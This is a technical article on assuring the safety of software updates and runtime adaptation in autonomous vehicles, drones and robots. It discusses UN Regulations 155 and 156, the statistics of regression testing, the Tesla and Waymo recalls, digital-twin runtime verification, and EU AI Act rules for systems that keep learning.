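Many of these controls are legally required in the European Union and other places that apply UN Regulations 155 and 156. Regulation 155 requires a manufacturer to have a cyber security management system, assess the risks to each vehicle type, protect the vehicles against those risks, and keep monitoring for attacks once the vehicles are on the road.

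Regulation 156, on software updates, requires the manufacturer to know which software versions its vehicles have, identify the vehicles each update is meant for, and assess whether the update affects safety or anything an authority has approved. If it affects an approved system, the manufacturer may need a new or extended approval before releasing it. The vehicle must accept only authentic, unaltered updates. If a wireless update fails, the vehicle must be able to return to the previous version or reach a safe state.

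These duties cover unauthorised changes more thoroughly than inappropriate ones. Regulation 156 requires manufacturers to assess an update's effects, but it does not specify how many regression runs are needed or how large an increase in failure rate is acceptable.

### Arguing that the changed system is still safe

An assurance case for version 1 of a system does not automatically apply to version 2. Bloomfield and colleagues, who wrote their templates at the consultancy Adelard for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), divide the argument about future changes into three claims. The examples in this table are invented:

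| Claim | Example for a shuttle | A doubt that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The agreed changes are adequate | A retrained detector is the right answer to missed pedestrians | It reports more false pedestrians, and the shuttle brakes too often |
| The developers implement and deploy the changes correctly | The detector passes its tests and reaches every shuttle | Two shuttles still have the old version |
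| The organisation can manage future changes | It has procedures for urgent corrections and replacement parts | The supplier stops making the camera |

Bloomfield and colleagues advise developers to compare the risk of an update with the risk of not updating, since leaving a known flaw in place may be more dangerous than correcting it with limited testing. They also recommend releasing changes to a small part of the fleet first if their effects are hard to predict, as they often are with machine learning.

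During a gradual release, vehicles with different versions will meet on the road, so the developers also have to show that they interact safely. Suppose version 1 waits at a narrow bridge until an oncoming shuttle moves, while version 2 waits for eye contact or a hand signal from a driver. Two shuttles that met there would block each other, whichever versions they ran. The developers would need to test all three pairings, because tests with a single shuttle would not reveal the problem.

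If developers retrain an algorithm, Bloomfield and colleagues expect regression tests to show that it performs as well as before. They warn that simulated test cases for modified machine-learning components can be difficult to define, and suggest analysing the impact of the change to find suitable tests and running additional tests. In their worked example, they leave the doubt about re-verification in the argument because the new test evidence may not remove it.

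### Why regression tests miss rare failures

Suppose an update raises the probability of a certain failure from 1 in 10,000 runs to 3 in 10,000. If developers test the update in 1,000 independent runs, the chance of seeing at least one failure is 1 − 0.9997^1000, or about 26%. Roughly three times out of four, they will see no failures even though the update has tripled the risk. They would need about 10,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

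One failure in 10,000 runs still does not show that the update caused it. The old version has a 63% chance of failing at least once in the same number of runs, so a rule that rejects every update with a failure would block most harmless ones. To tell the two versions apart, developers need more runs and a higher limit:

| Number of runs | Reject the update after | Chance of rejecting a harmless update | Chance of rejecting the worse update |
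|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 failure | 10% | 26% |
| 10,000 | 1 failure | 63% | 95% |
| 30,000 | 7 failures | 3% | 79% |

These figures assume that the twin reproduces whatever causes the failure.

Developers need far fewer test runs if they know which situations an update might affect. Suppose the failure occurs only near stopped school buses, which appear in 1% of the scenarios, and the update raises the failure rate in those scenarios from 1% to 3%. Then 300 runs with school buses provide as much information as 30,000 mixed runs. The change request should therefore identify the situations that an update might affect. However, developers often fail to anticipate the most troublesome side effects, so this approach can miss them.

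A gradual release can reveal faults that the twin missed. If 100 vehicles each encounter the relevant situation 20 times a day, they collect 10,000 examples in five days. At a failure rate of 3 in 10,000, there is a 95% chance of at least one failure in that time. In effect, this is a regression test on public roads, so it is acceptable only if other safeguards make individual failures unlikely to hurt anyone.

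The Safety Critical Systems Club accepts that developers may have to weigh a clear improvement in common situations against possibly worse performance in rare ones, and expects them to justify the choice with a structured argument. A separate safeguard, such as an independent emergency brake, can make this argument easier. Without such a safeguard, developers are asking people to accept a risk that the developers have not been able to measure.

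### Tesla's emergency braking update

Two recalls in the United States show how authorised updates can introduce faults. Manufacturers there certify their own vehicles but must report safety defects to NHTSA, which publishes the reports. Because the companies write them, the reports are good evidence of what a company admitted but may omit unflattering details.

Tesla reported the first case in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021). Late on 23 October 2021, the company sent a new software version to drivers testing its "Full Self-Driving (Beta)" driver-assistance system. The next morning, drivers began to report false collision warnings and sudden automatic braking.

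Tesla traced the fault to two chips in the car's computer. In certain standby modes, one chip goes to sleep to save power. With the new version, communication between the chips could break down when the car woke up. The neural networks that process video on one of the chips then ran irregularly and sometimes calculated a negative speed for another vehicle. The car could then warn of a collision or brake for no reason, and the vehicle behind might run into it.

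According to Tesla, the update introduced this communication fault, so the update was an inappropriate adaptation. Tesla did not report an attack or a missed approval step. Signature and integrity checks would not have prevented the false braking, because the cars were running exactly the software Tesla had released.

Tesla did not describe its pre-release tests, so it is unclear from the report whether they omitted the sequence that caused the fault or included it but failed to detect the fault. An ordinary driving simulation could easily miss the fault because it usually begins with all systems running. A software-in-the-loop test might not represent the two chips. To detect the fault, testers would have had to put the real computer to sleep, wake it and then let it drive in simulated traffic.

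Once Tesla knew about the problem, its engineers reproduced it reliably within a day. This suggests the fault was not especially hard to trigger once someone knew the right sequence, and a hardware-in-the-loop test of that sequence might well have caught it.

Tesla's response followed much of the procedure in ARC3-2. The company cancelled the update on cars that had not installed it and, on the others, switched off the warnings and automatic braking or restored an earlier version. Switching off emergency braking ended the false alarms but removed a useful protection. On Monday morning, after a night of tests, Tesla began distributing a corrected version and switched the functions back on.

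In an amended report to NHTSA in December, Tesla counted 39 customer reports and no known crashes or injuries. It also raised the number of affected cars from 11,704 to 11,728 without explaining the difference. Tesla had identified the cars from its software release records, and even a 24-car error matters if those records determine which cars receive a correction.

### Waymo's cars and stopped school buses

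In the United States, drivers generally must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo reported that its driverless cars sometimes slowed or stopped for such a bus but then drove on too soon.

The cars had an older feature meant to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users were about to do. Using the new predictions, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then moved off to clear the way, although it was supposed to stay stopped.

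Waymo says this behaviour "only manifested" with the August release. The update therefore introduced the fault, even though one of the two features involved was older. Testing the new prediction method on its own might not have revealed anything wrong, because the danger arose from how the rest of the software used its predictions.

Waymo did not say in the report how it had tested the release. A suitable regression test would have needed a stopped school bus, a closed-loop simulation and the right rule for failure. A monitor that checked only whether the car stopped would have missed the fault. The test should fail if the car passes the bus before the bus has switched off its lights and retracted its stop arm, so the simulation has to continue until then.

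The two companies took very different amounts of time to correct their faults:

| | Tesla | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Release of the faulty version | 23 October 2021 | 20 August 2025, in wide use from mid-September |
| First known sign | 24 October, reports from drivers | 22 September, found by Waymo's monitoring |
| Distribution of the correction | From 25 October | 5 to 17 November |
| Affected vehicles | 11,728 | 3,067 |

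The difference probably has much to do with how noticeable the faults were. A driver immediately notices unexpected braking and can report it. A driverless car that passes a school bus may have nobody inside, and the ride may look normal in the data unless someone has written a rule to detect the violation. Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October while investigating an increase in such events. The company knew of 12 related traffic citations but no collisions.

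Waymo's safety chief later said that its cars handled thousands of school bus encounters every week (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). If there were 3,000 a week during the seven weeks of the citations, the rate would be one citation per 1,750 encounters. At that rate, 1,000 simulated encounters would have had only a 44% chance of including a failure. The true failure rate was probably higher, since not every violation leads to a citation, but the example shows that a fault common enough to alarm a school district can still go undetected in a fairly large test.

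### Why the violations continued

Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo believed its correction made the cars better than human drivers in these situations. The school district in Austin, Texas, told NHTSA of five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. By late January, the district had documented 23 incidents in total, and Blad reports that they continued after the December recall.

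Because Waymo distributed the correction over 12 days, the date of a November incident does not always show which version the car was running. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the regulator NHTSA asked Waymo for the exact version involved in every incident, including hardware and software updates. It also asked for all related tests and simulations and for every relevant design change since March 2020. A company can answer such requests only if it has kept good records from the beginning.

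At least one later incident had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistant whether the bus had active signals. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the assistant wrongly answered "No". The car then passed the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out, as did five other vehicles.

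A regression test of the driving software alone could not have found this failure, because the car will always wait if the simulated assistant always gives the right answer. In its request, NHTSA defined the system to include anything "on or off the vehicle" that contributes to its operation, and testers need a similarly broad definition. They could, for example, have the simulated assistant answer wrongly in 5% of runs and check whether the car still refuses to pass an extended stop arm that its own cameras can see.

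The August release may not explain every earlier violation either. Schools in Atlanta had recorded nine violations since May 2025, about three months before the release, although Blad does not give their individual dates. Waymo may have corrected one cause while others remained.

NHTSA has since opened an inquiry into whether the correction worked, because most of the known incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing it. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* quotes Waymo's reply that it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. The number of incidents alone cannot show whether the correction worked, since the fleet may have driven more and schools may have watched more closely after the first reports. A fair comparison would divide each software version's violations by the number of school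 buses that cars running it encountered.

### Comparing a drone with its declared twin

Checking a vehicle's software signatures and integrity requires access to its software. Other vehicles usually lack this access and can only observe its behaviour. *Digital Twins for Trust Building in Autonomous Drones through Dynamic Safety Evaluation* (Iqbal, Buhnova and Cioroaica, 2023) suggests a way for drones to check each other without such access.

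In one proposal, a drone gives its partner a simplified model of its intended behaviour, called its digital twin. The model is a state machine, a list of states with rules for moving from one to another. It has 23 states, including object detection, lane changing and emergency braking, and reflects safety rules such as a minimum distance of 40 metres from other drones. The twin provides the drone's future positions, and the partner compares the declared behaviour with what the drone does. If they don't match, the partner can keep away, slow down or stop.

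This comparison could reveal some hidden changes. Suppose an attacker reduces the minimum distance from 40 metres to 25, and the partner can measure distances to within 3 metres. The partner would probably notice, because any measurement below 37 metres shows a violation. If the attacker reduces the distance only to 38 metres, the measurements will range from 35 to 41 metres, and many of them will look acceptable. A stricter limit would catch more changes but would also raise false alarms whenever a gust pushed the drone off course.

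A change that rarely affects behaviour is much harder to find. If the altered drone misbehaves once in 10,000 encounters, a partner that observes 100 of them has about a 1% chance of seeing the misbehaviour. An attacker could also make the software behave normally until it receives a certain signal, so the partner would see a mismatch only after the attack had begun.

An attacker who controls the drone may also be able to change the declared twin so that it matches the drone's new behaviour. The manufacturer could prevent this by signing the twin and tying it to a particular software version. It would then have to issue a new twin with every update that changes the drone's behaviour, because otherwise a legitimate improvement would look like an attack.

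Iqbal and colleagues also want drones to consider a partner's reputation among the drones that have worked with it before. Like any other test evidence, reputation applies only to the software version the partner was running at the time. If a drone has completed 500 flights without trouble and received new software last night, its good record is evidence about the old software. Drones that record their experience with a partner should therefore also record its software version.

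The proposal is a proof of concept. Iqbal and colleagues worked through an example with two drones but did not measure how many hidden changes the comparison would detect or how often it would raise a false alarm. Researchers could measure both by making known changes to a drone's software, as Awaad and colleagues did with Apollo, and flying the altered and unaltered versions in the same conditions.

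Even a well-tested comparison could not replace an integrity check, which can detect an altered file before the drone takes off. But the comparison could also help detect changes that leave every file intact. A drone with a worn motor or a badly calibrated sensor will pass the integrity check, but its partner may detect that it no longer flies as declared.

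## Systems that adapt during operation: an incubator and a mobile robot

Some machines change their own controllers while they run, for example because a floor is slippery or a part has worn out. They may have to do this within seconds, which leaves engineers no time for regression tests and release approval. A digital twin can do part of this checking automatically by predicting the effect of a new controller setting before the machine uses it.

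### An incubator with an open lid

In *Formally Verified Self-adaptation of an Incubator Digital Twin*, Wright, Gomes and Woodcock (2022) chose a system simple enough to model fully, an incubator made from a styrofoam box with a heated plate (the heat-bed), a fan and temperature sensors. Its controller switches the heater on and off in a fixed rhythm, such as 10 time steps on and 30 off. The twin compares the measured temperatures with its predictions and changes the rhythm when necessary.

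Two equations describe the temperatures of the heat-bed (T_H) and the air in the box (T_A):

C_H × dT_H/dt = P − G_H × (T_H − T_A)

C_A × dT_A/dt = G_H × (T_H − T_A) − G_B × (T_A − T_R)

P is the heater's power and T_R is the room temperature. G_H determines how easily heat passes from the bed to the air, and G_B determines how easily it passes from the air to the room. C_H and C_A determine how much heat the bed and the air can store. Opening the lid has the same effect as making G_B about ten times larger.

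The complete loop works as follows:

1. **Detect a deviation.** A Kalman filter, which combines predictions with measurements to estimate the current state, shows that the box no longer behaves as the model predicts.
2. **Gather data.** The box runs normally for a while, 12 seconds in the experiment.
3. **Re-estimate the parameters.** The twin repeats a simulation with different parameter values until it matches the new measurements.
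4. **Propose a new rhythm.** The twin simulates several rhythms and picks the one that best keeps the air at 41 °C.
5. **Estimate the remaining uncertainty.** The twin replaces single parameter values with intervals. These must be wide enough for the predictions to contain the measurements, but otherwise as narrow as possible, because very wide intervals would contain everything and predict nothing.
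6. **Compute every temperature the box could reach** with the new rhythm and any values in those intervals.
7. **Check these temperatures against the safety requirements**, which Wright and colleagues wrote in signal temporal logic.
8. **Apply or block the change.** In enforcing mode, a violation blocks the new rhythm and shuts the system down safely. In monitoring mode, the twin only reports the violation.

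### How reachable sets work

The result of step 6 is a reachable set, which contains every state that the system could be in at a given time. An even simpler box, in a room at 20 °C, shows how the calculation works. Its heater adds 2 °C per minute. Each minute, the box also loses between 5% and 10% of the difference between its temperature and the room's, but nobody knows the exact figure. At the start, its temperature is between 40 and 41 °C. After one minute, the extremes are:

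lowest = 40 + 2 − 0.10 × (40 − 20) = 40.0 °C

highest = 41 + 2 − 0.05 × (41 − 20) = 41.95 °C

Repeating the calculation gives the reachable temperatures for later minutes:

| Minute | One simulation with average values | Reachable temperatures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.5 °C | 40.0 to 41.0 °C |
| 1 | 41.0 °C | 40.0 to 42.0 °C |
| 5 | 42.5 °C | 40.0 to 45.3 °C |
| 10 | 43.8 °C | 40.0 to 48.6 °C |

Suppose the box must stay at or below 45 °C for ten minutes. The single simulation passes, but the real box could reach 48.6 °C. The correct verdict is "unknown" because some possible values satisfy the requirement and others break it. The verdict would be "true" with a limit of 50 °C and "false" with a limit of 39 °C.

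More precise measurements can turn an unknown verdict into a definite one. For example, if measurements show that the starting temperature is between 40.4 and 40.6 °C and the loss is between 7% and 8%, the box reaches at most 44.7 °C in ten minutes, so it meets the 45 °C limit.

For most systems, software cannot calculate the exact reachable set, so it calculates a larger one that encloses it. Checking the larger set can't miss a dangerous state that the model allows, but it may block harmless changes. A crude method might treat the two temperatures in the formula for the highest value as independent and combine a box at 41 °C with the smaller heat loss of a box at 40 °C, which is impossible. After ten minutes, these errors would widen the range to 34.3–51.8 °C, and the method could no longer confirm that the temperature stays within even the 50 °C limit. Wright and colleagues used Flow*,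 a program that tracks dependencies between values and therefore produces tighter ranges.

### A change that passed and still caused overheating

In the experiment, another numerical model took the place of the physical incubator. An earlier test with the real box had confirmed that it was realistic to simulate an open lid by increasing G_B. The simulated lid opened after 500 seconds and closed after 1,500. Wright and colleagues began with two requirements and added the one for the heat-bed after seeing the results:

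| Requirement for the next 1,000 seconds | Original loop, lid opens | Original loop, lid closes | Repaired loop, lid opens | Repaired loop, lid closes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The air settles between 36 and 46 °C | Met | Violated | Violated | Met |
| The air never exceeds 60 °C | No violation reported | Violated | Met | Met |
| The heat-bed never exceeds 70 °C | Violated | Violated | Met | Met |

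When the lid opened, the original loop switched to maximum heating. The check correctly predicted that the air would return to the required range, but the heat-bed had to become very hot to achieve this. At a steady temperature, the air receives as much heat from the bed as it loses to the room, so:

T_H − T_A = (G_B / G_H) × (T_A − T_R)

With the experiment's parameters, the ratio G_B / G_H is about 0.33 when the lid is closed and 3.3 when it is open. To keep the air at 36 °C in a 21 °C room, the heat-bed must therefore be at about 41 °C with the lid closed and 86 °C with it open. By the time the lid closed again, overheating was unavoidable because the heat stored in the bed flowed into the air.

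The first check missed this danger because it assumed that the lid would stay open. The intervals allow for a parameter whose exact value is unknown, but they assume that the value stays the same. Flow* can also handle parameters that vary during the prediction, but the ranges it computes are then much wider.

With the added limit on the heat-bed, the check rejects the first change too, early enough to shut the heater down. Wright and colleagues also repaired the loop so that it proposes only rhythms that keep the bed below a threshold, such as 60 °C. A bed at 60 °C cannot heat the air above that, but with the lid open it can warm the air only to about 30 °C, so the repaired loop then fails the first requirement.

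The twin could not have found this repair by itself, because the original requirements did not cover the heat-bed. A person had to recognise the hazard and write a rule for it.

Wright and colleagues do not report how long the computation took, saying only that time was not an issue for such a simple system. They expect the calculation to become a bottleneck for more complex systems and suggest computing reachable sets in advance. Doing so would help only in situations the developers have foreseen. Even collecting data for 12 seconds may take too long for a vehicle, since a shuttle bus at 20 km/h travels 67 metres in that time.

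In a later tutorial, *Runtime Verification of Autonomous Systems utilizing Digital Twins as a Service*, Kristensen, Bonizzi and colleagues use the same incubator, but their twin responds to an open lid by lowering the target temperature to save energy. A monitor checks that this happens within three seconds of the twin detecting the open lid. If it doesn't, a passive monitor raises an alarm, while an active one changes the system's behaviour. Because this rule checks only whether the adaptation happens on time, and not whether it is safe, it can supplement a check of reachable temperatures but can't replace one.

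### A small robot on a bumpy mat

In *Digital Twin Enabled Runtime Verification for Autonomous Mobile Robots under Uncertainty*, Betzer, Boudjadar and colleagues (2024) used a twin to check a physical robot while it was driving. The robot, a TurtleBot3 Burger, has two wheels and a lidar. Its small onboard computer has little capacity for extra checks, so the Aarhus University team designed the twin to run in the cloud.

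The twin checks individual commands instead of new controllers. The robot calculates a speed command and sends it to the twin, together with its sensor data and actual speed. The robot carries out the command only if the twin approves it. Otherwise, the robot measures its surroundings again and calculates a new command.

The messages travel by MQTT, a protocol in which programs publish data under named topics on a server and other programs subscribe to those topics. A tool called TeSSLa turns written rules into monitors. Betzer and colleagues specified three:

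| Subject | Rule | Tried on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Braking | The braking distance must not exceed the distance to the nearest obstacle ahead | No |
| Speed | The commanded speed may exceed the actual speed only by less than a set tolerance | Yes |
| Lidar | A reading must not differ sharply from both of its neighbours | No |

The lidar rule is meant to detect dust particles and faulty readings, which usually affect only one beam. However, the published formula requires every reading to be close to both neighbours, so a sharp difference from just one of them is a violation. If a box stands one metre away and the wall behind it three metres away, the readings on either side of the box's edge differ by two metres. Both readings are correct, but they violate the formula. The formula should require each reading to be close to at least one neighbour.

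The team placed objects under a yoga mat and drove the robot over it at commanded speeds of 1.5 to 10 centimetres per second. The monitor could also correct the command by adding half of the difference between commanded and actual speed, up to the robot's maximum of 22 centimetres per second. If the commanded speed is 6 centimetres per second but the robot drives at only 2, the corrected command is 6 + 0.5 × (6 − 2) = 8 centimetres per second.

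Without the monitor, the robot got stuck on the first bump after about 100 seconds and came free only when the programmed speed rose at around 250 seconds. It then got stuck again until the end. With the monitor, it crossed the first bump at about 125 seconds and got over two more. The mean squared difference between commanded and actual speed was 41% lower with the monitor, falling from 0.0017 to 0.0010. Its square root, which gives a typical error, fell by 23%, from 4.1 to 3.2 centimetres per second.

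These figures come from one run with the monitor and one without, so chance may explain part of the difference. The experiment also tested performance more than safety. The monitor responded to a stuck robot by commanding more speed, but the braking rule was not active. That rule should prevent the robot from hitting something when it comes free.

Betzer and colleagues measured the robot's speed with a program that calculates movement from the lidar alone, because one common mapping program relies partly on wheel sensors and reported that a stationary robot with spinning wheels was moving. With that data, the twin would have detected no difference between the commanded and actual speeds and would have approved every command.

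### Learned controllers and larger machines

Neither experiment checked a controller that had learned its behaviour. Reachable sets are harder to compute for neural networks, and the survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) notes that early methods often overestimated the sets significantly. Newer methods have made progress, and *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) describes a way to use reachable sets during training and planning. It was tested on robot manipulation, four-rotor drones and systems with up to 72 dimensions, whereas the incubator's model has only two temperatures.

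Another approach relies on statistical evidence instead of a mathematical guarantee. In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) trained neural controllers in simulation while gradually enlarging the region in which tests supported their safety. This region was about 6 times larger than a mathematically certified one for a cart that balances a pole, and 224 times larger for a simulated drone. The controllers also performed well in physical experiments with strong disturbances. But this method checks a controller before deployment, so one that keeps learning afterwards would need another check.

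Other projects do change the controller during operation. In *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025), the system monitors the performance of a robot's neural network, updates the network and then calculates a new controller with a model checker, a program that examines the possible behaviours of a model. The aim is to meet the requirements on average "as much as possible", which is weaker than excluding every unsafe state. *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026) applies a similar check to controllers written by a language model, using a model of the new environment before each run. Nobody has to trust the language model's output, but the guarantee still depends on how accurate the environment model is.

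*Robust Data-Driven Control for Nonlinear Systems Using their Digital Twins* (2025) addresses this dependence with a method that uses recent measurements to bound the difference between an imperfect twin and the real system. The method recalculates its safety guarantee as new data arrives.

Work on larger machines is less advanced. The partners in the EU-funded project RoboSAPIENS want to add a step to the adaptation loop that checks every planned change, and a second check in the robot's controller to confirm that the first check's assumptions still hold. Their planned demonstrations include an autonomous vessel, warehouse robots and a robot that takes apart used products. By June 2025, they had mainly produced modelling languages, architectures and software templates, according to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*. *Out of Distribution Detection in Self-adaptive Robots with AI-powered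 Digital Twins* (2025) applies twins to a vessel and a service robot, but only to detect unfamiliar conditions, not to approve changes.

None of these projects shows a full-size vehicle using its twin to approve changes to its own controller. The methods have advanced separately, and a vehicle would need to combine them, run them quickly, and model a whole street.

### Can online learning be unauthorised?

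In online learning, a system continues to learn while in use. The Safety Critical Systems Club treats this as a special case in its guidance. It argues that a learned change cannot be unauthorised because the developers examined the learning mechanism before release, so whoever approved the system also approved its continued learning.

This is consistent, and it avoids the absurd requirement that a person approve each of the thousands of tiny changes a system may make in an hour. The club still considers some learned changes inappropriate, and the guidance lists ways to prevent them, such as penalising risky behaviour, restricting what the system may try, and letting it request help.

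A manufacturer can approve a learning mechanism without approving every behaviour it might produce. Suppose a shuttle learns how much distance to keep from pedestrians, and a group of people spend weeks stepping towards it and jumping back. The shuttle may learn to pass pedestrians at 30 centimetres. Its learning mechanism has worked as designed and nobody has broken into the software, but outsiders have changed its behaviour in a way the manufacturer never agreed to. If developers classify the change only as inappropriate, they may look for a flaw in the learning method and overlook the people who manipulated it.

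The alternative is to approve a range of changes. The manufacturer could allow the shuttle to learn any distance between 1 and 2 metres, and a separate program could reject everything else. A distance of 30 centimetres would then be unauthorised even if the approved learning mechanism had produced it. Approving a range is more useful for safety evidence because anyone can check whether a setting is within it.

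It also takes more work, because the manufacturer has to show that every setting in the range is safe, along with every combination if the system can change several settings. The range may exclude a good solution that nobody anticipated. For a neural network with millions of weights, limits on individual weights would give little assurance of safety, so the manufacturer would have to limit the system's behaviour instead, such as its speed or its distance from pedestrians.

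### Pre-determined changes in the EU AI Act

Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act applies a version of this idea to high-risk systems that continue to learn. A change to such a system does not require a new conformity assessment if the provider determined it at the initial assessment and described it in the technical documentation. Other changes can count as a substantial modification, which requires a new assessment.

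The Act applies directly to few autonomous vehicles and robots. Its Annex I divides product laws into Sections A and B. The Act's duties for high-risk systems apply directly to certain products under Section A, such as a surgical robot with an AI safety component that needs independent assessment. For products under Section B, which include cars and drones, the EU instead has to take those duties into account when it writes the rules for each sector.

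The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation, moved machinery (including many mobile robots) from Section A to Section B. The European Parliament (2026) adopted the final text on 16 June. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that this move means the Act's technical duties for high-risk AI no longer apply to machinery. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* criticises the resulting gap, because the European Commission has until August 2028 to add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation.

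According to KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the duties for AI in products now apply from 2 August 2028, and those for the separate list of high-risk uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027. ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force* (2026) gives traffic management infrastructure as an example of an Annex III use. A system that controls traffic signals could therefore fall under the Act before any of the machines discussed here.

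Soares (2026) points out in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* that systems already on the market before the deadlines have to comply with these duties only if someone significantly modifies them. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline. The modification rule is difficult to apply to a system that changes slightly every day, since each change may be too small to count as significant.

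### When the twin learns from false data

A twin that updates itself can approve a dangerous change if its data are wrong. Suppose the simple box from the earlier example really loses 5% of the temperature difference per minute, but a faulty sensor makes it appear to cool twice as fast. The twin estimates the loss at 9.5% to 10.5%. To keep the box at 41 °C, it proposes heating by 2.1 °C per minute and calculates where the temperature will settle:

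lowest = 20 + 2.1 / 0.105 = 40.0 °C

highest = 20 + 2.1 / 0.095 = 42.1 °C

Both values are below the 45 °C limit, so the twin approves the change. The real box warms toward 20 + 2.1 / 0.05 = 62 °C and passes 45 °C in the fifth minute. The calculation is correct, and the intervals fit the false measurements perfectly.

An attacker could cause the same failure deliberately. The configuration Betzer and colleagues published for their robot sends data unencrypted through a public MQTT test server. This is acceptable for a laboratory demonstration, but on a working robot with the same setup, anyone who knew the topic names could publish false speeds or commands. Signing the messages would keep outsiders from doing this but would not catch false readings from a broken sensor.

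Using several sensors provides some protection. Wright and colleagues suggest including the whole range of readings when estimating uncertainty. If a second sensor correctly reads a 5% loss, the twin has to account for every value from 5% to 10.5%. The reachable temperatures then extend to 62 °C, so the twin can no longer approve the change. However, one bad sensor can block every adaptation, including necessary ones. The sensors also have to fail independently, unlike two sensors on the same damaged cable.

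Developers can also reduce the damage from a wrong approval, for example by setting a fixed limit that the twin cannot change. The incubator could have a thermal switch with its own sensor that cuts the power when the heat-bed reaches 60 °C. The switch would work even if the twin were wrong, but it would also prevent the incubator from staying warm with its lid open. Fixed limits are harder to find for vehicles, because stopping does not always make a car safe, whereas an incubator is safe with its heater off.

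A fallback controller is more flexible. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the established Simplex principle, in which a monitor transfers control from a complex, learned controller to a simple one when safety conditions are at risk. Developers have to build this second controller and verify that it keeps the system safe or makes it safe again. The monitor also has to switch early enough. In the incubator experiment, switching off the heater once the lid had closed would have been too late, because the heat-bed was already above 70 °C. Switching earlier is safer but interrupts the better controller more often, sometimes unnecessarily. The monitor also needs trustworthy data of its own, or the false readings that made the twin wrong will make the monitor wrong too.

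The machine must also stay safe if it loses contact with its twin. A robot that waits for approval before each command needs a rule for what to do when no answer arrives. It can stop, which is simple but makes it dependent on its network connection, or continue, which requires an onboard controller that is safe without the twin. The rover in *A Case Study on the Application of Digital Twins* (2025) listens for a regular signal from its twin, and control can pass between the two in either direction.

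*Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) divides the work differently, between a remote workstation and a small computer on the device, a real cart that balances a pole. The workstation periodically updated the cart's controller, while the onboard computer ran the controller together with a built-in safe behaviour. The controller relied less on this behaviour as it improved. The machine therefore needs enough computing power for the safety functions, which reduces the savings from moving the twin to the cloud. Developers also have to test the machine with the connection, without it, and at the moment the connection fails.
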